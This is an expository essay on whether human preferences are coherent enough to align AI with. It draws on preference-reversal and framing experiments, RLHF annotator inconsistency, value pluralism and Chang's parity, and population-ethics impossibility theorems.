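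Choosing also tends to favour the option that is better on whichever feature seems most important. In another experiment that Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% of them would choose the programme that saved more lives. It is hard to say which group made the error. The people who chose may have neglected cost, or those who filled in the figure may have concentrated on the numbers and given too little weight to the lives saved.

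Economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This result fits the error view if people learned in those markets to express rankings they already had, and the constructive view if they formed their rankings there. To decide between the two views, we would need to know whether the same people would have arrived at the same ranking in different markets.

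Some people see nothing to correct in their inconsistent answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with a student who chose a safer bet over a long shot all three times. He priced the safer bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for 400, leaving him 150 points poorer and holding neither bet. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his answers, he said he was. Of the 11 students interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after the experimenter took them through such a money pump, and two refused to change anything.

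### Framing effects

The wording of the options can matter as much as the kind of answer. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. In one group of 152, 72% chose to save 200 people for certain rather than take a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group chose between the same two options, described in terms of deaths. In this group, 22% chose the option in which 400 people would die for certain over a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

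Each student saw only one version, so the experiment did not show that any individual was inconsistent. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students (72% minus 22%) would have switched from the certain option to the gamble when the wording changed. They presumably valued saving lives under both wordings, but they lacked a settled view about when to gamble with lives.

### Ratings that train AI systems

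RLHF relies on answers of this kind. Annotators judge a model's outputs, and developers treat their judgements as preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues think this is reasonable when one output is clearly better, but doubtful for questions about harm, political neutrality or emotional support. They distinguish four kinds of response. Their examples come from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored AI replies. In each example below, one person gave different scores to identical replies.

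| Kind of response | Example | Cases | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask better questions and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A reply that merely repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
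| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Use it for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose telling these apart by asking again under conditions that should not change the answer. Developers can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of two replies, or use a different item that involves the same value. A score that changes when the same person sees the same item later suggests a non-attitude, while one that changes with the wording suggests a constructed preference. These checks will miss an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developers meant something else, because her answers are consistent.

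The PRISM evidence is weaker than it first appears. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs in which one person had scored replies to similar prompts, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores were at least 15 points apart. But giving different scores to different replies is not inconsistent, and the AI's replies were identical in only 65 of those 136 pairs. In 44 of the 65, the replies also came from the same model, and these are the cases in the table. Because the table includes only cases of inconsistency, it cannot show how common inconsistency is.

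The researchers also sorted the cases partly by whether they thought anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content, so all 25 non-attitudes came from small talk or factual questions. Only four of the 44 cases were about ethical or political values, and the researchers classed none of these as non-attitudes. A person who gives a greeting three different scores may still have firm views about honesty.

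PluriHarms, a set of prompts that 100 annotators scored for harmfulness from 0 to 100, is closer to questions of value. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that they judged to make the same request in different words. In 16.7% of the 281 comparisons, an annotator's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it. In four other pairs, one prompt seemed clearly worse, but in 7.9% of comparisons the annotator scored the other prompt more than 15 points higher. This is better evidence of sensitivity to wording, though a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse.

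### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the least consistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifts the average rating by 13.2 points out of 100. If so, developers' choice of whose answers to count would greatly affect what a model learns about harm.

Both figures depend on how they measured inconsistency, and for this they did not use repeated or reworded prompts. They had three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For every annotator and every theme in which she had rated at least five prompts, they calculated

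$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of her ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally many of her ratings picked at random}}.$$

They interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, but the measure partly penalises people for distinguishing between mild and serious cases. Suppose five prompts about privacy range from trivial to dangerous, and an annotator scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If her ratings across all prompts are about equally spread out, her ratio will be near 1, even if she would give the same scores a month later. An annotator who gives every privacy prompt 90 has a ratio of zero for that theme, even if he gave the scores little thought.

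The 13.2 points are the gap in average harm ratings between the more consistent half of the annotators, who gave higher ratings, and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that, or 6.6 points. The flipped verdicts come from a simulation in which groups of five annotators voted on each prompt. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. Ghafouri and colleagues do not explain how these counts give 18.6%, and they say it is still an open question whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

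They also answer several objections, including that the annotators were not paying attention. They reply that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, and that they vary with wording and content. Inattention is therefore unlikely to explain all of the results, but it could still explain some, including the three scores for "Hello".

Another objection is that a richer model of noise, with separate settings for each annotator and item, could account for the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistent annotators tend to give permissive ratings, and that the four kinds of response need different treatment. The first point depends on the doubtful ratio, but the second is a good one. If someone with no preference between two replies picks at random, the Boltzmann formula for noisy choice assigns the replies equal utility, as if the person had judged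 them equally good.

They reply to the objection that such checks cost too much by noting that developers could start by repeating about 5% of the items, which would add \$250 to a \$5,000 project. Repeating items would test stability much more directly than the ratio does. They concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in companies' data, or how much the problems affect the finished models.

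### From unstable answers to absent values

Even a well-measured inconsistency does not show that a person has no values. The same person could find the reply about Kanye West fair one day and evasive another. She may value both fairness and frankness all along, and give more weight to whichever comes to mind. Similarly, the job-seeker may have no settled preference among the jobs, but she does value pay, meaning and free time, and she constructs her answers from them.

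Ghafouri and colleagues accept much of this. They say that an annotator who prefers one reply to another in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. This is a random-utility reading, which treats the variation in her answers as information about how much she favours each option. But the 75% depends on which contexts the researchers include. If she prefers the cautious reply whenever the question mentions children, her percentage will rise with the number of such questions. A reward model should learn changes like this one, which reflect something she cares about, but not changes that merely follow the order of the replies on the screen. Someone has to decide which changes reflect what she cares about, because her answers alone do not show this.

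People can also say what they want from AI when researchers ask them open-ended questions. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed short statements by the 1,500 PRISM participants about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the statements, and no other value came up in more than a quarter. Many participants also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request, which a comparison of two replies cannot capture. These findings make it implausible that unstable scores reflect a general lack of values. But they do not show that the stated values are stable, because the statements averaged 40 words and, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale acknowledge, probably reflect what was on people's minds at the time.

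Filtering can therefore remove the wrong people. An annotator who cares about both protecting vulnerable users and treating adults as capable of handling information may give more varied harm ratings than someone who cares only about protection. If developers drop her for inconsistency, the remaining ratings will look more consistent but will no longer represent someone who takes both concerns seriously. Ghafouri and colleagues do recommend keeping genuine but unsettled preferences. But they admit that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical behaviour, and the inconsistency ratio cannot distinguish either of them from a real conflict.

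### Whether there is anything to align with

This evidence is descriptive and does not establish the normative reading. If someone has no preference between two replies, there is nothing to contradict her other preferences. Her preferences are incomplete, and they look contradictory only because she had to choose one of the replies anyway.

This view poses a different problem for alignment from the error view, on which there is a preference behind the answers that better modelling could recover. If the preference forms in response to the question, the question's wording and the answer format help produce it, and a reward model will learn their effects along with whatever the person cares about. Collecting more answers to the same questions in the same format would only make those effects easier to mistake for the person's values.

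How serious this is depends on what the AI is supposed to align with. For many pairs of outputs, a person probably has no existing ranking for the AI to align with. She may well have values it could align with, but values such as truthfulness and free time leave many particular choices open, and she may need help to settle them. Slovic and two colleagues recommended that people who run surveys on the worth of environmental protection think of themselves as architects, "working to build a defensible expression of value", rather than archaeologists uncovering what is already there.

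An architect has considerable power over the result. Slovic cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who worried about this in medicine. A doctor who explains the options helps construct the patient's preference, and MacLean argued that doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient. Slovic adds that quite different justifications for a treatment could be equally legitimate if the patient has thought them through. So if someone starts with no preference, two equally careful processes might lead her to different considered preferences.

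## The view that values conflict without contradicting one another

A person can also lack a settled preference even when she knows what she values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* retells the best-known case, from Jean-Paul Sartre. A French student whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940 wanted to fight, but his mother lived with him and he was her one consolation. He felt obliged both to fight and to stay with her. More careful questioning would not obviously have produced a ranking, because he had good reasons on both sides.

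Value pluralists think such conflicts arise because many different things are worth caring about. Berlin, whose view Spizzirri applies to AI, also held that nobody can fully realize all the basic values. If he was right, the normative reading is partly true, because what people value does conflict and reflection won't always resolve the conflict. But conflict is less serious than contradiction, because an AI can still do better or worse by someone whose values conflict, whereas no outcome could satisfy contradictory principles.

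### Two promises for seven o'clock

The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus made this distinction precise in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980). She defines a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all the rules in every circumstance that arises there. McConnell points out in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts* (1988) that this mirrors how logicians define consistency for sentences, which are consistent if they could all be true together.

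In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Beirlaen (2011) describes Mary, who has promised to meet one friend at the airport at seven and another at the gym at seven. The two places are far apart, so she cannot keep both promises, but she could have if one friend had suggested ten o'clock. The rule that people should keep their promises therefore passes Marcus's test, and Mary's conflict comes from the timing of her appointments.

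Bernard Williams had made the same distinction in *Ethical Consistency*, a 1965 essay. He confined himself to conflicts in which the world, rather than logic, prevents someone from doing everything she ought to do. He set aside cases like that of a man who thinks he ought to avoid all blood sports and also ought to go foxhunting, since the man could not do both in any possible world. Williams doubted that such cases raised any interesting questions of their own.

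Marcus's test is rather lenient. "Keep every promise" and "break every promise" pass it together, because nobody can violate either rule in a world without promises. To exclude such cases, the test must require a world in which the rules have something to apply to. Mary's rule also passes this stricter test.

McConnell objects instead that passing the test does not help anyone decide what to do. A defence lawyer must keep her client's confidences and be candid with the court, but she cannot do both if her client lies under oath. The two duties are consistent, since both can be met in a possible world where clients never lie, but that does not help a lawyer whose client has just lied. McConnell concludes that philosophers who want a moral theory without dilemmas are really looking for guidance. The same goes for people who write rules for AI systems. They may be able to show that the rules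 are consistent, but they still need to specify what the system should do when two of them conflict.

### Whether a dilemma leads to a contradiction anyway

Some philosophers argue that a genuine dilemma produces a contradiction after all. Suppose Mary ought to go to the airport and ought to go to the gym, but cannot do both. By the principle of *agglomeration*, someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, so Mary ought to do both. But "ought" implies "can", so it is not the case that she ought to do both.

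Williams avoided the contradiction by rejecting agglomeration. He said that a person in Mary's position thinks she ought to do each of the two things, but does not think she ought to do both. Beirlaen replies that people need agglomeration for ordinary reasoning. For example, Smith ought either to fight in the army or to perform alternative service, and as a pacifist he ought not to fight. Everyone would conclude that he ought to perform alternative service, but the standard proof begins by combining his two obligations. Beirlaen therefore proposes that obligations combine only when it is possible to fulfil both.

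This repair also has an awkward consequence. Standard logics of obligation hold that if Mary ought to go to the airport, then she ought to go to the airport or sell her car. She can go to the gym and sell her car, so Beirlaen's rule combines this obligation with her promise to go to the gym. She then ought to go to the gym and either go to the airport or sell her car. Since she can't go to both the gym and the airport, she can meet this combined obligation only by selling her car.

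Another argument does not rely on agglomeration. If Mary ought to go to the gym, and going there means staying away from the airport, then she ought to stay away from the airport. But she also ought to go to the airport. The argument assumes only that nobody ought both to do something and not to do it, and that anyone who ought to do something ought to do whatever it involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these assumptions as harder to give up than agglomeration.

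People who reject dilemmas can say that Mary ought to keep one promise or the other, just as a rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning people ought to save one of them and does no wrong whichever she saves. This may well be the right account of obligation, but it is compatible with the pluralist view of values. A value conflict only requires that someone lose something she cares about, which can happen even if she does nothing wrong.

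Williams thought that people's feelings supported his view. Someone who notices that two of her beliefs conflict can drop the false one and lose nothing. Someone who sets aside an obligation may still feel its pull as regret. Agamemnon sacrificed his daughter so that his expedition against Troy could go ahead, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams* prefers "anguish" to "regret" for what he might have felt. It avoids "remorse", which would suggest that he thought he had simply done wrong. Marcus went further and argued, according to the abstract on PhilArchive, that even guilt is still appropriate in some dilemmas.

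Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that was outweighed. Regret is indeed weak evidence of obligation. A guest who leaves a good party to catch the last train may be sorry to go without thinking that she ought to have stayed. But her regret suggests that she still values what she gave up, which is enough for a value conflict.

### The small-improvement argument

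Pluralists often say that values are *incommensurable*, meaning that no common unit measures them. In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) warns against confusing this with *incomparability*, which means that two options can't be compared at all, whether as better, worse, equally good or in some other way. No unit measures both the pleasure of apple pie and the worth of a lifetime achievement, yet the achievement clearly contributes more to a good life.

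The argument that Spizzirri builds on Berlin has a gap. A utility function requires only that a person rank all her options, including gambles, in a way that meets the coherence axioms, and she might do that even if her values have no common measure. The pluralist therefore needs to show that some pairs of options cannot be ranked at all, even as equals.

Chang's *small-improvement argument* is meant to show this. Someone might, for example, choose between apple pie and lemon sorbet purely by how good each tastes to her now.

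1. She tries both, and neither tastes better than the other.
2. Pie with whipped cream tastes better to her than plain pie.
3. Pie with whipped cream still does not taste better to her than the sorbet.
4. If plain pie and sorbet were equally tasty, anything tastier than the pie would also be tastier than the sorbet. The pie with cream is tastier than the pie but not tastier than the sorbet, so the pie and the sorbet are not equally tasty.
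5. So the pie is neither better than the sorbet, nor worse, nor equally good.

The argument works only if all the comparisons concern the same thing, here the taste of the pie. If the improvement were a free holiday with the pie, the offer would be better but the taste would be the same, and the argument would fail.

The same test works for careers. Someone who cannot choose between law and philosophy often still cannot choose if the law firm offers a slightly higher salary. If she had thought the two careers exactly equal, any rise should have decided the matter.

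### More than one utility function

Preferences like these are incomplete, so no single utility function can represent them. A set of functions can. Call the set $U$, and let each function in it be one reasonable way of weighing her values against each other. She prefers one option to another only if all the functions agree:

$$x \succ y \quad \text{exactly when} \quad u(x) > u(y) \text{ for every } u \text{ in } U.$$

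Suppose she scores careers on pay and on intellectual excitement. She thinks pay should count for between 40% and 60% of the total, but no figure in that range seems more correct to her than the others. Because the score is a weighted sum, she only needs to check the two ends of the range.

| Career | Pay | Excitement | Total if pay counts 40% | Total if pay counts 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 3 | 8 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
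| Law | 8 | 3 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Law, small rise | 9 | 3 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Law, large rise | 11 | 3 | 6.2 | 7.8 |

The two functions rank law and philosophy differently, so she has no preference. They still rank them differently after the small rise, although both rank law with the rise above law without it. After the large rise, both rank law above philosophy. A single function would not produce this pattern. For example, if pay counted for exactly 50%, law and philosophy would tie at 5.5, and the small rise would put law ahead.

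Preferences of this kind cannot form a cycle, because if every function ranks X above Y and Y above Z, every function also ranks X above Z. They also satisfy independence, provided that each function values gambles by their expected utility. A person can therefore be torn between two careers without holding contradictory preferences, though this leaves open whether rationality also requires completeness.

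### Ignorance, vagueness or parity

Perhaps she can't rank the two careers because one is instead better and she does not know which. Chang replies that people have authority over some of these comparisons. Nobody else can correct the diner about how good the sorbet tastes to her. The same holds for some weightier comparisons, such as whether severe pain for a week would be worse than a moderate headache for a year. If the cream is too slight an improvement to notice, Chang suggests making the improvement larger with more cream and a pinch of cinnamon.

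A defender of the ignorance explanation can answer that some comparisons are harder than others. Pie with cream differs from plain pie in only one way, so it is easy to say which is tastier. Pie differs from sorbet in many ways, so the margin of error could be far wider. A noticeable amount of cream could still be too small to settle the comparison with sorbet, even if one dessert does taste better. Chang's point about authority is a good answer when the question is how something tastes to the person now, but a weaker one for careers, because people do discover that they misjudged what a career would be worth to them.

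Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that Sartre's student would still have found his choice hard if he had known exactly what he could contribute to the war and how his mother would fare. This seems right, but the difficulty could still have come from not knowing how much each fact mattered. Wang notes that a minority of philosophers think all such difficulty comes from ignorance.

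Another explanation, a version of which the philosopher John Broome defends, is that "better" is vague. As the lawyer's salary rises, law goes from clearly worse than philosophy to clearly better. In between, there may be no fact about which is better, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. The set of utility functions suits this view well, because each function can represent one way of making "better" precise. However we make it precise, law will be better than philosophy, worse or equal. A defender of this view can therefore say that one of the three must hold, although it is indeterminate which, whereas Chang says that none of them holds.

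Chang objects that vagueness would make these choices too easy. If it were merely indeterminate which career was better, a person could decide by tossing a coin, which she thinks would be a mistake. Wang agrees that Sartre's student should not toss a coin, but disagrees about a choice between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, where tossing a coin seems fine even if neither city is better and they are not equally good. If so, whether someone may toss a coin depends at least partly on the stakes, and Chang's objection is much weaker.

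Even if the small-improvement argument succeeds, it does not establish what relation holds between the careers. Chang proposes a fourth relation, *parity*. Options on a par are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. The difference between them has a size but favours neither option. For example, two student essays might both deserve a B, one original but poorly developed and the other well written but unoriginal.

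Chang denies that the careers are simply incomparable, because people choose careers for reasons, and if two careers were incomparable there would be no overall reason to choose either. Joseph Raz, who believes in incomparability, thinks that a choice between incomparable options can still be rational. If a pear and a banana are incomparable, a person's desire for the pear can make it rational for her to take it. Chang replies that Raz counts this desire twice if the original comparison already included it, and changes the question if it did not.

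Chang argues that someone whose options are on a par can create a new reason to choose one by committing herself to some feature of it, such as the excitement of philosophy. She can also drift into a career without committing to anything. Pluralism about values does not depend on the claim that commitments can create reasons, which is more controversial than the claim that some options cannot be ranked.

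### How conflict comes to look like inconsistency

The career-chooser's answers will sometimes form a circle if an experimenter makes her answer every question. Suppose she effectively tosses a coin between law and philosophy, and again between philosophy and law with the small rise, but prefers law with the rise to law without it 95% of the time. Her three answers will then form a circle a quarter of the time.

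In nineteen out of twenty of these circles, she will have picked law over philosophy, philosophy over law with the rise, and law with the rise over law. Only one in twenty will go the other way, because that requires her to turn down the rise. Under the Boltzmann formula, the two directions would be equally likely. So when conflict leads people to pick arbitrarily between some options, their choices can show a pattern that random Boltzmann errors would not produce.

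In May's experiment on marriage partners, the students who chose in a circle all went round in the same direction. A fixed rule like the job-seeker's explains this much better than arbitrary picking does. If the students had been so torn that they picked arbitrarily on all three pairs, about a quarter would have chosen in a circle, which is close to the share who did, but almost certainly not all in the same direction. Conflict among values can therefore lead to circular choices through arbitrary picking or through a fixed rule.

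### What a reward model does with a hard choice

Reward models for RLHF typically use the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each option a single score and applies the Boltzmann formula to two options at a time, with $\beta$ included in the scores. An option that scores $g$ higher than the other is therefore chosen with probability $1/(1+e^{-g})$. Developers fit the scores to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible.

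Suppose two replies, A and B, are good in different ways, and A+ is a slightly improved version of A. Annotators split evenly between A and B and between A+ and B, but 95% prefer A+ to A. Each pair has the same number of judgements.

At the best fit, the model predicts as many wins in total for each reply as the reply actually had. B won half of its comparisons, so its score must lie exactly midway between those of A and A+. If $d$ is the gap on either side of B, then the wins of A+ require

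$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} + \frac{1}{1+e^{-2d}} = 0.50 + 0.95,$$

which gives $d \approx 0.66$. The fitted model then predicts the following:

| Comparison | Annotators | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A+ beats A | 95% | 79% |
| A+ beats B | 50% | 66% |
| A beats B | 50% | 34% |

All three predictions are wrong by about 16 percentage points, and collecting more judgements in the same proportions would not change them. The model also scores B above A, by half as much as it scores A+ above A, although the annotators were evenly split between A and B. An AI trained to maximise these scores would learn to produce B rather than A, even if that meant giving up a little of something else the model rewards.

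A set of utility functions does not have this difficulty. Suppose half of the functions rank B above both A and A+, the other half rank it below both, and all of them rank A+ above A. If each judgement follows one function drawn at random, with a 5% chance of error, the model reproduces all three figures.

These figures rule out a single set of scores with the same amount of noise in every comparison, which is what the standard model assumes. They do not prove that the annotators' values conflict. One stable ranking, with B between A and A+, could produce the same figures if people find unlike replies so hard to compare that they are almost guessing. The figures also do not show that any one annotator is torn, since half of the annotators might firmly prefer B while the other half firmly prefer both versions of A. To rule out such a split, the developers would have to ask the same person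 all three questions several times.

### Handing hard choices back to people

Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that if machines are to share human values and make choices for people, they should face hard choices too. She defines a hard choice as one between options that are on a par. When a machine faces one, she wants it to stop and wait for a person to decide.

Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes Chang's project to build systems of this kind. The project challenges what she calls the trichotomy assumption, that one option must always be better than, worse than or equal to another. In recruitment, for example, a system would compare candidates by the employer's criteria and flag any hard choice for the hiring committee. The committee would then decide which values mattered most in that case, and its decision would also shape how the system works in future. The researchers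 are also designing an app that would use a language model to take people through their own hard choices and ask what they are willing to commit to. The project is small, lasting a year and using simplified "toy" models, so it is still a proposal with prototypes rather than a tested method.

Using the committee's decision to shape later ones fits badly with Chang's own theory. She says that a commitment does not bind people in the future and that they can withdraw it a moment later. If the committee chooses an original candidate over a reliable one in March, it has not decided that it should prefer originality in June. A system that adjusts its weights after each decision would gradually turn hard choices into easy ones, and it might stop asking the committee about them.

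Wang raises several objections to Chang's proposal. Chang doesn't say which kinds of AI she has in mind, although a language model that discusses a choice is very different from a program that steers a car. People have long relied on ordinary software that cannot recognise hard choices, so Chang needs to explain why AI should have to. Stopping to ask a person is also often impractical. A car that handed every hard choice about risk to its driver would be dangerous and would defeat the purpose of automating the driving. Wang also thinks it unhelpful to define hard choices by the reasons a person has, as Chang does, and then apply the definition to machines that do not respond to reasons.

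The last of these objections matters least in practice, since a recruitment system could flag the right cases without responding to reasons. The worry about delay is more serious, but how serious depends on the setting. A hiring committee can postpone its decision, and people choosing a career or medical treatment usually have time to think.

### Why optimisers miss hard choices

Wang's own argument is about systems that pursue several objectives at once. A self-driving car typically scores each possible path for safety, comfort, progress and other things, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios. Because every path gets a single number, one of any two paths must rank higher or the two must be equal. The method therefore assumes completeness, which rules out hard choices.

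Pareto optimisation compares options without weighting the objectives. It discards an option only if some other option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. One study compared hundreds of policies for allocating liver transplants this way, on total deaths, regional fairness, distance travelled and other outcomes. The researchers could rule out the policies that failed this test and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

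But an option can survive this test without being part of a hard choice. Preventing a genocide and eating a piece of cake both survive, because eating the cake is better in one respect, yet nobody finds that choice hard. The test also cannot distinguish options that are equally good from options that cannot be ranked. Three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges would both survive, whether a shopper was indifferent between the bundles or unable to rank them. A system's uncertainty about what to do is no better as a sign of a hard choice, since the system might assign each option a probability of 50% because it lacks information or because the options are equal.

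According to Wang, this causes three problems for alignment. Developers cannot specify the right weights if no precise weights are right. People may reasonably distrust an agent that never finds a decision hard. And choices become unreliable evidence of values, because someone who picks Lisbon may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking it over.

Wang's remedy is to give the system several reward models with slightly different weights and let it prefer an option only if all of them agree. When they disagree, the system treats the choice as hard. This design implements the set of utility functions, and it passes the small-improvement test for the same reason. Wang presents it as a concept, does not test its feasibility, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

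The designer must still decide which weightings belong in the set. In the example of law and philosophy, the reward models disagree after the small rise because the set includes weightings that count pay for as little as 40%. If the designer had set the minimum at 46%, every model would rank law higher, and the system would recommend it without reporting a hard choice. If no precise weight is correct, it is hard to see why a precise minimum would be. What disagreement among the models means also depends on how the designer chose them. If she included some weightings because she was unsure what the user wanted, the system will report her uncertainty as the user's hard choice. Wang criticises other methods for confusing the two, but the proposed method avoids this only if its designer has already separated them when choosing the weightings.

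Language models complicate the argument because they readily describe choices as hard and explain why. Wang replies that such a model is playing the part of someone deciding, not weighing objectives of its own. This distinction may not matter for a system that only has to detect when its user faces a hard choice. Wang accepts that developers could in theory train a model to predict which choices people find hard, but doubts that they could collect the data, since most people do not distinguish a hard choice from indifference. The small-improvement test offers a way to avoid this problem, because respondents need no theory of hard choices to compare A with B, then A+ with B, then A+ with A. As with the annotators, researchers could use the answers to distinguish a hard choice from equality more easily than from ignorance.

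Recognising a hard choice does not settle it. People can settle one by deliberating until they form a new preference. Wang argues that no current AI can do the same, because it cannot revise its own objectives as freely as people revise theirs, and that it might be dangerous to build one that could. That leaves asking a person, which takes time, or picking at random, which is quick. But an AI that picks afresh each time could exchange A+ for B today and B for A tomorrow, leaving its user with A, which she definitely likes less than A+. It could avoid this by recording what it has given up and refusing to exchange for anything worse than an option on that record.

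## The view that considered moral principles contradict one another

Sartre's student would have faced no conflict if Europe had been at peace. Some philosophers think that moral principles can clash whatever the circumstances, because they are principles for ranking possible outcomes and no ranking satisfies them all. If people still hold such principles after careful thought, the normative reading is true in its strongest form, and their values are contradictory as well as conflicting.

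The best candidates for contradictory moral principles come from population ethics, the study of how to rank outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Any contradiction lies within the views of a single person who accepts all the principles, even though the examples involve thousands or millions of lives.

### The mere addition paradox

The philosopher Derek Parfit published the most famous example in 1984. Three populations can illustrate it. "Welfare" means how well a life goes for the person living it, and a life with welfare above zero is worth living.

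| Population | People and welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 1,000 at 100 and 1,000 at 20 | 120,000 | 60 |
| B | 2,000 at 70 | 140,000 | 70 |

Each of these judgements is plausible:

1. *A+ is not worse than A.* The original thousand are exactly as well off as before, and the extra thousand have lives worth living.
2. *B is better than A+.* It has more welfare in total, more on average, and no inequality.
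3. *B is worse than A.* Everyone in B has a worse life than anyone in A, and larger numbers do not seem to make up for that.

These three judgements cannot all be true: A is not better than A+, B is better than A+, and A is better than B. The last two imply that A is better than A+, which contradicts the first. Anyone who keeps the first two must therefore accept that B is not worse than A.

That may seem tolerable because 70 is still a good life, but the same reasoning applies to B. We can add 2,000 people at 14, then compare the result with 4,000 people who all have 49. Each round doubles the population and cuts everyone's welfare to 70% of its previous level, so after $n$ rounds there are $1{,}000 \times 2^n$ people with welfare $100 \times 0.7^n$. After thirteen rounds there are 8,192,000 people at about 0.97, whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit's *Repugnant Conclusion* is the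 claim that, however many people have excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

Each round shows only that the new population is not worse than the previous one, and "not worse than" does not carry over from round to round if some populations cannot be ranked. In the earlier example of careers, law was not worse than philosophy, and philosophy was not worse than law with a small rise, but law was worse than law with a small rise. So someone who thinks populations can be on a par could accept every round and still hold that the last population is worse than A.

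### A theorem without the gap

Later results close the gap. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, sets out a simple theorem from an unpublished book by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. It has four conditions, all of which assume that other things are equal:

- *Quality*: at least one population in which everyone has the same very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
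- *Inequality Aversion*: take any well-off group, any lower level of welfare, and any level in between. If a large enough second group is at the lower level, it would be at least as good for everyone in both groups to be at the level in between.
- *Egalitarian Dominance*: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare and is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
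- *Dominance Addition*: making everyone better off and adding people with positive welfare does not make a population worse.

No ranking satisfies all four. To see why, suppose that A is a population of the kind that Quality requires, and compare it with three others:

| Population | People and welfare |
|---|---|
| A | 1,000 at 100 |
| M | 1,000 at 101 and 999,000 at 1 |
| Y | 1,000,000 at 2 |
| Z | 1,000,000 at 3 |

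By Quality, A is at least as good as Z. By Egalitarian Dominance, Z is better than Y. By Inequality Aversion, Y is at least as good as M, provided that 999,000 people are enough (if not, a larger number will do). So A is better than M. But M results from making everyone in A slightly better off and adding people with lives worth living, so by Dominance Addition M is not worse than A.

The proof relies on transitivity but not on completeness, so a person who leaves some populations unranked still cannot satisfy all four conditions. Different circumstances would not help either. Mary's rule about promises passes Marcus's test because she could keep both promises on a different timetable, but the four conditions apply to every possible population, including those that nobody will ever have to choose between.

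### What each escape costs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* lists eight ways of dealing with that conclusion. According to the entry, theories that avoid it tend to have other implications that are just as hard to accept.

One way to avoid the contradiction is to deny that adding good lives is harmless. If we rank populations by average welfare, A+ is worse than A, because the average falls from 100 to 60. But by the same standard, adding ten people in torment to A, at −50 each, would be better than adding the thousand people at 20, because it would lower the average only to 98.5.

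Rejecting Dominance Addition is not enough in any case. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, does without any such principle and proves that no ranking, even an incomplete one, satisfies five other conditions. Egalitarian Dominance is one. Informally, the rest are:

- *General Non-Extreme Priority*: a slight loss to one person can be worth accepting if enough other people have excellent lives instead of lives barely worth living.
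- *Non-Elitism*: a slight loss to one person at the top can be worth accepting if it brings enough worse-off people up to the level just below.
- *Weak Non-Sadism*: there is some number of people with some negative level of welfare such that adding them is no better than adding any number of people with positive welfare.
- *Weak Quality Addition*: adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding a certain number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

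Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* gives shorter proofs of Arrhenius's results and corrects an apparent problem with the one he favours most. According to Moberger's *Impossible Ethics* (2024), the philosopher Erik Carlson questions the technical assumption that a finite number of slight losses separates a very good life from a very bad one. Without this assumption, some lives could be so good that no number of lesser lives would outweigh them. But it is hard to believe that a long series of slight losses, such as one more day of headache each time, could never turn an excellent life into a bad one.

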